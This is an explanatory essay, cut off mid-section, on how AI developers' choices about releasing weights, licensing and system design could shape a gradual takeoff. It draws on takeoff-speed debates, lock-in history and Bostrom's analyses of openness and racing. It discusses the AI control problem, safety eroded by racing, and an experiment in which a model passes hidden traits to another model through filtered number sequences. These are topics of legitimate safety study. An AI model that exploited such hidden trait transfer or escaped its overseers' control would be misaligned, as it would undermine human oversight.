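# How early choices about openness, licensing and design could shape a gradual AI takeoff

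## What a gradual takeoff is and which early choices are meant

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers expect it to be short and hidden, while others expect a gradual takeoff, continuous and visible enough for governments, rival companies and the public to respond while it happens. If the takeoff is gradual, much might depend on decisions that AI developers make early, while the systems are still limited and the habits around them are still easy to change.

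A company that has just trained a strong new model has to decide whether to publish it or keep it behind a paid service and, if it publishes, on what terms others may use it. Its engineers have already started on the successor, so the company must also decide how that system will reason, which tools it may operate and how it will connect to other companies' software. It will mostly decide for ordinary reasons, such as revenue or a rival's launch next month. Could any of these decisions still matter in ten years, when the model is obsolete?

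### What the developer decides

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training, without asking the developer. A customer who uses the same model through a website has no copy of the weights, so the developer can change the model, refuse a request or close the account.

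An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The licence determines what people may do with them. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, including in a closed commercial product, and does not require later versions to use the same licence. A copyleft condition requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same open terms. Some developers add use restrictions, which forbid specific uses such as weapons development or surveillance. A model counts as open-source AI only if people are free to use, study, change and share it, and have what they need to do so. Whether that includes the training data is disputed.

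Architecture means an AI system's parts, the form of its reasoning, and its connections to tools and other systems. A developer can build a model that answers a question and stops, or an agent, which pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools with little human input between steps. The developer can have the system write out its reasoning in ordinary language or let it reason in a form that nobody can read. All these decisions matter most for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, because releasing one can give people something they could not already get elsewhere.

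### How fast "gradual" can be

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. The research group AI Impacts summarises his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff runs from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for when AI has reached either point.

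In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic measure that avoids the problem. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build. He therefore expected somebody to build the worse version first, and expected it to transform economies and armies almost as much. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he traced the dispute to whether weaker systems will have transformed the world before powerful AI arrives. He expected that they would, and his opponents did not.

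The word "slow" is misleading here. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent, near the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes more than two decades. A reply to the forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple model. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so total output is the sum of the two, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 100, because the total then rises from 200 to 400 over the next year. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is a little over 1 and the total is about 101. The economy therefore almost exactly doubles in those four years, which puts this case on the border between Christiano's slow and fast takeoffs.

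If AI output instead multiplies by 2.5 each year, total output nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is clearly slow by his definition. Yet in that time AI output rises from a twentieth of human output to twice human output, and a parliament that needs three years to pass a statute would have time for only one attempt.

The post itself suggests that growth figures probably would not give much warning, because it is hard to draw a plausible curve in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. Other measures are meant to avoid this problem. The presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from AI that could readily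 automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

In the sense that matters most to a developer with a new model, a takeoff is gradual if other people can see the change and act on it before it is over. Such a takeoff could still take only a few years. In the opposite scenario, called foom, one small project's AI outgrows the rest of the world within hours to months. A licence written five years earlier would then be almost irrelevant, unless it had influenced that project.

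### How well the premise holds in late 2026

For several years, AI progress looked fairly gradual. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives 41 minutes for OpenAI's o1, the best model available at the end of 2024, and 2 hours 53 minutes for the best model METR had tested a year later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 soon reached about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. Those figures are already out of date, and by September 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, compared with tasks that take seconds in 2023.

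That last comparison comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a warning by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the 22 authors. They describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady, and think this may change. They worry that better AI systems, acting as a larger and faster research workforce, could produce still better systems, until years of advances fit into months or less. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

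Four frictions slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time (a large training run can last three months or more). Chan and colleagues rely on estimates suggesting that, once AI does all the research, the automated workforce would grow fast enough to outweigh these diminishing returns and cause an explosion in progress. If these estimates held and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues concede that the data are thin and the models simplified. They judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably approaching it.

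Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to locate the threshold. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability. Efficiency affects its own further improvement by two routes. Directly, past advances make the next one harder or easier to find; call this effect *a*, the percentage change in the pace of improvement for each 1 per cent of added efficiency. Indirectly, efficiency raises the ability of AI systems (effect *c*), and abler systems speed up research (effect *b*). Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or training compute, when

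*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and the process gradually stops unless somebody keeps adding people and machines. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. To quantify this, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. On their calibration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents came into use is 9 per cent, so the loop was not self-sustaining, though it appeared to be strengthening. Two of them had already cautioned, in a July note for METR (2026), that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

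METR published newer evidence on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The estimate warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

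A doubled pace does not contradict the economists' finding. Their condition is that acceleration would continue even if outside inputs were held constant, and a developer can speed up a great deal without meeting it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a formal model and concludes that a system can also enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible.

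The premise of a gradual takeoff looks weakest on whether outsiders can see the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from a single jump. The broader acceleration shows up when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders find it difficult to get a strong sense of the rate because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. He defended redacting details by saying they could help others go faster.

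Several forecasters changed their forecasts sharply after the report, and Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. One of them, Eli Lifland, previously had a median estimate of around 2030. Christiano, who is closely associated with the slow-takeoff view, now expects very rapid progress very soon and calls for a pause. Mowshowitz himself gives the 2027 date somewhat less than even odds.

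Some serious writers still doubt that AI self-improvement will lead to runaway growth. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will grow with every added agent and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that truly runaway growth requires the time for each cycle of self-improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months.

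So far, AI is improving through a succession of models over months, much more slowly than in a foom scenario. But the public sees only part of this process, and sees it late, and a company that publishes a model in late 2026 cannot count on having ten years for the effects to build up. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of betting on one date. It seems sensible to judge early choices against a range of futures too.

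### What an early choice must do to count

A release, licence or design can shape the outcome only if it has a lasting effect and someone can predict the direction of that effect well enough to bring it about deliberately.

In a crowded field, a company that holds back a model changes very little if a rival publishes an equivalent one a month later. It would go too far to conclude that technology follows its own course whatever anyone decides. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe for assuming roughly that. He borrows an image from the history of weapons, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. In his account, organised opposition, conflict and the order of earlier events can all redirect a technology whose course seemed fixed. This shows that decisions can matter, but not that a single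 developer's decision will.

The effects of an early choice about a model last only if they survive the model's replacement by later ones, and most do not. Some persist through lock-in, the state in which the burden of leaving an established option outweighs what any single user would gain by leaving. Published weights persist because copies remain in circulation. In a faster takeoff, an effect has to last fewer years, but it may have to survive just as many generations of systems, and developers could drop the old arrangement at each one.

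Aiming is the condition most open to doubt, and the economist Robin Hanson bases a general case for waiting on that doubt. Jedlička's argument supports early choices on the first condition but weakens the case for them here, because if the future can branch and reverse, a well-meant choice may have almost any effect. Developers can't settle the matter by asking experts, because experts disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk in a large set of podcast interviews. Among others, it compared Yann LeCun, who considers catastrophic risks manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who considers lasting control of superintelligence impossible. The two agree on the present state of the technology but differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread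 quickly and countermeasures to follow, and on that view publishing a model's weights helps the defence. On Yampolskiy's view, publishing them gives more people the means to make a mistake that nobody can correct.

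## How an early software choice becomes hard to reverse

Economists call an outcome path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a standard example. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, more than half of the world's railway routes still use that gauge, although most engineers have preferred a broader one. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, much of the world might now use that gauge instead.

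No track or rolling stock from that period is still in service. The gauge has lasted because a railway almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so each new piece has to fit the old ones. An early choice about an AI model would need some similar way to outlast the model.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The best-known account of how this happens is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which describes two new technologies, A and B, that compete for the same users. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from use and other firms make compatible products. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

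Puffert adapts a set of payoffs from the article. A newcomer gets 10 from the technology she prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every existing user of the one she picks. While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, each newcomer picks the one she prefers. Once A leads B by 20 users, say 80 to 60, a newcomer who prefers B gets 16 from either technology (10 + 6 from B, 8 + 8 from A). If newcomers in that position choose the leader, everyone who arrives later also chooses A, each adding to its lead, and the market is locked in.

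Until that point, each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one with equal chance. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, the lead follows a random walk between two barriers, like the fortunes of a gambler who bets on coin tosses until he is either rich or ruined. A's chance of winning from any position is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. The chances therefore lie on a straight line, from 0 when A trails by 20 to 1 when A leads by 20:

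chance that A wins = (A's lead + 20) / 40

From a tie, A wins with probability 20/40. Recruiting five extra users for A at the start raises the chance to 25/40, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. In this model, early pushes are no stronger than late ones, because the same five users add just as much when A is far behind.

| A's position when five extra users join | Chance of winning without them | Chance with them | Gain in points |
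|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| Trails by 15 | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Trails by 20 (B has just captured the market) | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5 |
| Trails by 25 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When B first captures the market, A's supporters could still reopen the race by adding five users. But every newcomer now picks B, so after five more arrivals B leads by 25 and adding five users to A is no longer enough. The number they would need to add grows with each new arrival.

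The reason to act early is therefore that a push can come too late, and nobody knows in advance when the race will end. With these payoffs, a race lasts 400 arrivals on average. Half of all races end within about 300, but roughly one in seventeen is still undecided after 1,000. Somebody who waits until the 300th arrival to learn which technology is better has about an even chance of being too late. If the race is still undecided, waiting has usually done little harm, and the push can go to the better technology.

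A's odds also improve if the people who prefer it value it more. If they valued it at 11 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 30 to capture them, while A would still need a lead of only 20 to capture everyone else. A's chance of winning from a tie would then be 30/50, almost as high as with the five extra users.

Arthur drew some lessons for governments in the first version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). A small subsidy to a technology that has already lost will not bring it back, and a large one may drive out the winner. A government that clearly favours one technology does best to support it at the outset. Arthur was cautious about how often this would help, because the eventual value of a new technology is hard to judge and exploring many alternatives is expensive.

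This kind of lock-in depends on increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. If popularity instead raises costs, as it does for hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, the market settles into a predictable split and early accidents have no lasting effect. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of extra users level off soon enough. A popular AI service attracts tools and expertise, but its users also compete for scarce chips, so its returns are not obviously increasing or diminishing.

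The adopters in Arthur's model also cannot wait, switch or look ahead, and nobody owns or advertises the technologies. Companies do own AI models, and many customers can change supplier with little work. These differences make lock-in to a particular AI model less likely than it is for Arthur's adopters. In the 1989 article, however, looking ahead can strengthen lock-in, because people adopt whatever they expect later users to choose.

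### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the most famous case. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter over several years so that its type bars would jam less often, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the early 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers then brought out typewriters with no type bars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without type bars began offering QWERTY as well.

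David attributes QWERTY's persistence mainly to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typist's training was useful only on a matching machine. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy it, which gave the next typist more reason to learn it. Retraining typists cost more than changing keyboards, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David called these three conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversible investment.

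The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the idea that a better keyboard had lost to QWERTY. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine, Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that the evidence for Dvorak had been "cooked". Puffert accepts that David's figures came from dubious experiments. The studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and to the technical problems of the time.

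QWERTY is therefore weak evidence of harm from lock-in. The order of events may well have decided which keyboard won, but even that depends on how much training manufacturers themselves offered in the 1880s and 1890s, which neither side has established. The remaining loss is too small to justify retraining everyone.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that path dependence is a market failure only when somebody could have foreseen a better outcome and reaching it would have been worth the expense. In their view, other path dependence either does no harm or leaves people with an outcome they regret but could not have foreseen or would find too expensive to change. They doubted that anyone had found a real example of such a market failure.

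In another of Arthur's payoff tables, technology A gives each adopter 10 plus 0.1 per existing user, and B gives 4 plus 0.3 per existing user. B would be better for everyone once it had more than 30 users, but in Arthur's model every newcomer chooses A, so B never gains any. If B had an owner that paid each early adopter just enough to match A's initial 10, the first 20 adopters would cost it 63 units in total. If the owner then charged later adopters the amount by which B's payoff exceeds 10, it would recover the full 63 by the 41st adopter. A profit-seeking owner would therefore have prevented everyone from ending up with A, provided that it knew beforehand how good B would become.

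Puffert's main reply is that people usually lack this foresight while a technology is new. He also describes a case in which people could see the better option and still failed to adopt it. British railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although the historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries.

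The critics argue persuasively that harmful lock-in is rarer than popular accounts suggest. Their argument still allows early choices to have an effect, since an owner who subsidises a better technology before the market settles is making one. It also means that a developer needs a good idea of which option will turn out better. In the railway case, people knew which option was better but needed a change of ownership to act on it.

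### Gopher's fees and the free Web

At the start of 1993, two systems competed to organise documents on the internet. Gopher, from the University of Minnesota, presented them in menus. The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented at the physics laboratory CERN, connected them with links. Early that year the university announced that companies would have to pay for its Gopher server software, but schools and nonprofits could still get it for free. On 30 April, CERN put its Web software in the public domain.

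CERN's decision to put the web's code in the public domain was unusually deliberate. In his memoir *Weaving the Web* (1999), Tim Berners-Lee recalls that he first pressed CERN to release the code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. He changed his request when he heard that large companies might avoid software with any licence conditions. He had also seen developers turn away from Gopher after the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for it. CERN's declaration gave common standards and compatibility as its purpose. So the people who made the choice expected it to encourage adoption, though they surely did not foresee how much.

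The rival explanation for the Web overtaking Gopher is Mosaic, a browser from the University of Illinois that came out in the same months and displayed pictures within the text. Robert Zakon's *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* reports that in 1993 Web traffic grew by 341,634 per cent, from a tiny base, and Gopher traffic by 997 per cent. That is about elevenfold growth for Gopher in the year the fees were introduced, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fees killed Gopher outright. By spring 1994 the Web carried more traffic than Gopher on the main American backbone. Mosaic was not free for every commercial purpose either, but other companies could write a competing browser because nobody needed permission to use the Web's underlying methods.

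Mosaic probably explains most of the public's enthusiasm. The licence terms mattered more to companies and programmers deciding what to build on, and their decisions then gave the public more to look at. Both changes favoured the Web and came within a few months of each other, so no one can measure their effects separately. Minnesota released Gopher under the GPL in 2000, but by then almost nobody was choosing between the two systems. The change made no visible difference, much as a push in Arthur's model has little effect long after one technology has captured the market.

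Software companies soon began to use the theory on purpose. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company based the launch of its programming language Java on Arthur's ideas, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Sun promoted Java in 1995 largely as a way to run small programs inside web pages. Browser makers eventually abandoned that use, but Java had lasting success on company servers and, later, on Android phones. Sun was right that an early lead in users could last, but much of the benefit came from uses it had not been aiming for.

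### Linux, BSD and the lawsuit

People who think a licence can shape an industry usually cite Linux. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* credits the GPL with enabling the free distribution and collaborative development of Linux, which now runs all 500 of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Linux's rival in the early 1990s was BSD, a version of the Unix operating system that the University of California, Berkeley, published under a permissive licence.

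The argument for copyleft is that it makes it safer for rivals to work on a common version. When a company distributes an improved Linux kernel, competitors can use the improvements but can't turn them into a closed product. BSD's license let a company use everyone else's work and return nothing, and several companies did build closed products on BSD. If copyleft brings more improvements back into the shared code, each new contributor makes Linux more useful to the next, which is the kind of increasing return Arthur's model requires.

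Another explanation is a lawsuit, and it does not depend on contributors' incentives. In 1992 Unix System Laboratories, a subsidiary of AT&T, sued a company that sold a BSD system and later added the University of California to the case. Companies that might have adopted BSD had to worry that AT&T owned part of it. The parties settled in early 1994. According to *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999), a history by the Berkeley programmer Marshall Kirk McKusick, the university removed only three of the roughly 18,000 files in the disputed release and made minor changes to others. Linux reached version 1.0 in March 1994, after nearly two years of legal uncertainty about BSD.

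Timing mattered even before the lawsuit. Linus Torvalds, who began Linux in 1991, said in a 1993 interview that he would probably never have written it if a BSD version for ordinary personal computers had already been available. None came out until 1992. BSD's developers then split into separate projects, while most Linux contributors kept working on one kernel under Torvalds.

Other projects help separate the effect of the licence from that of the circumstances. GNU Hurd, a kernel the free software movement began before Linux, also used the GPL but never attracted many users. The Apache web server had a permissive licence and became the most widely used server software on the Web within about a year of its release in 1995. Copyleft is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared project to succeed. The licence may still have influenced which companies invested in Linux later,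 when they could see that it would survive. The evidence for that is better than the evidence that copyleft decided the original contest.

Torvalds chose the GPL deliberately, in early 1992, to replace a licence that had forbidden people to charge for copies. But he had introduced Linux the previous year as a hobby that would not be big or professional, so he is very unlikely to have planned to set the licence terms for the world's servers. Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, had the larger aim of keeping software free for its users, but he had expected GNU's own kernel to advance that aim.

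### An internet without proof of identity

The internet's early designers left behind protocols (rules for exchanging data between computers) that mostly did not check whether a message came from its stated source. The 1982 standard for email let a sender put any address in the "from" line. The system networks use to share which addresses they can reach relied on similar trust. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube within the country and announced a false route that took the site offline for users in much of the world.

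The internet's designers left security out of its core protocols partly because they had other priorities and partly because the technology available to them was limited. David Clark, one of the internet's chief architects, listed the original goals in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main goal was to connect existing networks, and the second was to keep communication going when parts of the system failed. Accountability for the use of resources was last, and protection against hostile users was not on the list. Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, has said that he worked on a secured version with the US National Security Agency, but that the technology was classified.

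Some people saw the danger while the network was still small. In 1973 the engineer Robert Metcalfe warned that sites on its predecessor, the ARPANET, were too easy to break into, and in 1989 Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a detailed account of weaknesses in the core protocols. The ARPANET's administrators could coordinate changes fairly easily, and on 1 January 1983 they made its few hundred computers switch to the core protocols used today. By the time crime made authentication valuable, no administrator had the authority to make the whole network switch.

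Engineers have been adding checks ever since. In 2012 they standardised a system for certifying who may announce a block of internet addresses, but it did not cover half of the routes in the older and more widely used address system until 2024. Even then, it could confirm a route's announced origin but not its path. Email took longer. In February 2024, more than forty years after the original email standard, Google and Yahoo began to require anyone sending bulk mail to their users to authenticate it. Google had already reported that an earlier, weaker requirement cut unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75 per cent.

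The delay happened for the same reason that the small coal wagons survived. A network gains little from certifying its routes until other networks check the certificates, and they have little reason to check while few routes have one. Google and Yahoo could overcome this problem for email because so many senders needed to reach their users. The early choices could be reversed, but only through coordination or by a few companies with great power over the rest.

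Building in authentication from the start might not have made the internet safer. X.400, a rival email standard with far more elaborate features, including security, lost to a simpler one, and a more demanding internet might have lost in the same way. Leaving out authentication may have helped the internet spread quickly, in which case the designers' real alternative was a secure network with few users. Reserving a small optional field for identity might have avoided this dilemma, but the designers would have had to guess correctly what later security methods would need. Developers now face a similar decision about the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other.

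### Signs of the same pattern in AI

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that AI research is path dependent. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the deep neural network, the type of system behind today's AI models. Researchers had its main elements by the end of the 1980s but lacked suitable machines. Progress came quickly around 2012, when they used graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker describes an image-recognition task that took Google 16,000 conventional processor cores in 2012. A year later, another team reported doing it with two such cores and four graphics chips.

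Once neural networks succeeded, chip makers began to design for the calculations they need, so a researcher whose idea depends on different calculations now starts at a disadvantage. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years. This pattern resembles David's account of the keyboard, with chips in place of typewriters and algorithms in place of typists' skills.

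Neural networks may simply have been the better approach, in which case the hardware affected only when they succeeded. Nobody knows how well the neglected alternatives would have performed with equal investment, and every dispute about lock-in has this problem. But even a delay could matter. Suitable chips for neural networks took more than twenty years to arrive, and a gradual takeoff might be over in much less time. Chip makers were serving people who played video games, so nobody chose this path for the sake of AI.

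Other writers expect AI to create path dependence as it spreads. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) list path dependence among the ways AI could amplify environmental harm once industries have built AI into their infrastructure. They base their framework on a literature review and illustrate it with six expert interviews, so it identifies a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Jedlička lists path dependence and lock-in among the social forces likely to become significant before or during AI's deployment.

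A developer's early choices might also influence its later models. The survival of published weights does not by itself affect what anyone builds next. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a more likely way for this influence to occur. In conventional software development, specifications, tests and logs mostly guide or record people's work. When AI agents write the software, they use these materials as instructions and feedback for the next round, and written policies can become rules that the agents follow directly. A company that uses its current models to build the next ones could therefore carry old assumptions forward without deciding to. It could also rewrite the files, and nothing in this process makes that as difficult as retraining a generation of typists on a new keyboard layout.

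Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's traits can pass to another model in ways that are much harder to notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on only the filtered sequences. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. If the result extends to more important traits, an early choice could persist through a developer's closely related models without having this influence on a rival's model trained from scratch.

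## How openness changes the race and the spread of power

A developer can influence its rivals far more directly by sharing its work with them. The best-known analysis of the consequences is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017). At the time, Google, Facebook and Baidu regularly published their AI research, and OpenAI had just been founded under a name that signaled openness. Bostrom examined whether somewhat more openness would make the arrival of superintelligence go better or worse.

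His answer depends on what the developer shares. A company can publish its safety research and keep its source code secret, or do the opposite.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's long-term assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Risky close to superintelligence, because rivals catch up; less costly while it is far off |
| Data | Similar to code, though many data sets suit only one application |
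| Safety methods | Good, provided they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because outsiders can prepare but the race may intensify |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who trust the leader's aims have less reason to race |

Bostrom favoured almost every form of openness in the short term. Any number of people can use the same code at once, so publishing it spreads the benefits at almost no cost. He argued that companies would keep some incentive to look for new ideas, despite the usual economic objection that they will invest less if they can't profit from what they find. Rivals need time to copy an idea, the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and a company can sell something that free software makes more valuable, such as technical support. He could not say whether forcing every company to be open would speed up AI or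 slow it down, but he thought a company's voluntary decision to publish basic research would probably speed it up. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time, mainly through economic growth.

Bostrom was writing about code and ideas rather than weights. A competitor that downloads an open-weight model gets the product of an expensive training run but does not necessarily learn how to train a better one. Publishing weights therefore probably helps companies far behind more than it helps those close to the frontier.

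### The leader's margin for safety

Bostrom's long-term concern is the control problem, or how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. If the last part of the solution takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system works, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first. A developer with only a month's lead must either skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. It faces the same choice if the safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

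Open code and ideas shorten such leads, because competitors who use the same algorithms differ mainly in their data and computing power. They also let more competitors get close to the front. Each additional competitor makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and makes it harder for all of them to agree on a pause.

Openness can also help with safety. Developers get much less feedback on whether a system is safe than on whether it works, so they deceive themselves more easily about its safety. Outside researchers could correct that bias, and may be more willing to work on safety for the public good. Bostrom takes this benefit seriously. But a developer can let outsiders work on safety and examine its plans without publishing everything, and he recommends this kind of partial openness.

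### Who gains influence

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom agrees that a closer race makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits. Who gains depends on which resource is scarce. If computing power is the main limit, sharing algorithms favours whoever can buy the most chips, and influence roughly follows existing wealth and power.

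If progress is limited mainly by missing ideas, sharing can favour small groups. In a simple model by Bostrom, building the AI takes several key ideas, and every researcher has the same chance of finding each one, say 10 per cent. If development is secret and three ideas are missing, a lone researcher has a one in a thousand chance of finding them all. A team of ten has a 28 per cent chance, about 276 times as high. If everybody publishes and only one idea is still missing, the team is only 6.5 times as likely as the lone researcher to find it. With enough people working alone, one of them could easily finish first.

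A wide spread of power could also be dangerous if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a cheap engineered microorganism that can devastate the natural environment. If many independent groups could make one, somebody would eventually release it. Preventing this might require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be harder to establish if many groups already have advanced AI. It could still represent a great many people, so someone can consistently want a singleton and oppose rule by a small group.

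People also cannot rely on several AIs to keep one another in check, because all of them may have the same flaw if developers build them from the same published code.

### Present and future people

Bostrom's verdict on openness partly depends on whose interests count. He estimates that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, and greater openness would bring it forward by a year but raise the risk of human extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today could accept almost 1 percentage point of extra risk in return. That would be a terrible trade for someone who also counts future generations, because it would sacrifice, on average, nearly 1 per cent of all future lives to avoid one year's delay.

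Bostrom doubts that small changes in openness would much affect when advanced AI arrives. He thinks people alive today have a better reason to prefer a close race, which is that it would spread power more widely and make it more likely that many people get some share of a future civilisation's resources. Those resources could be so vast that a person would gain far more by going from no share to a small one than from a small share to a large one. A close race could therefore be in their interest even if, as Bostrom believes, it raises the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future.

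### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a mathematical model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score finishes first, where

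score = capability − safety level.

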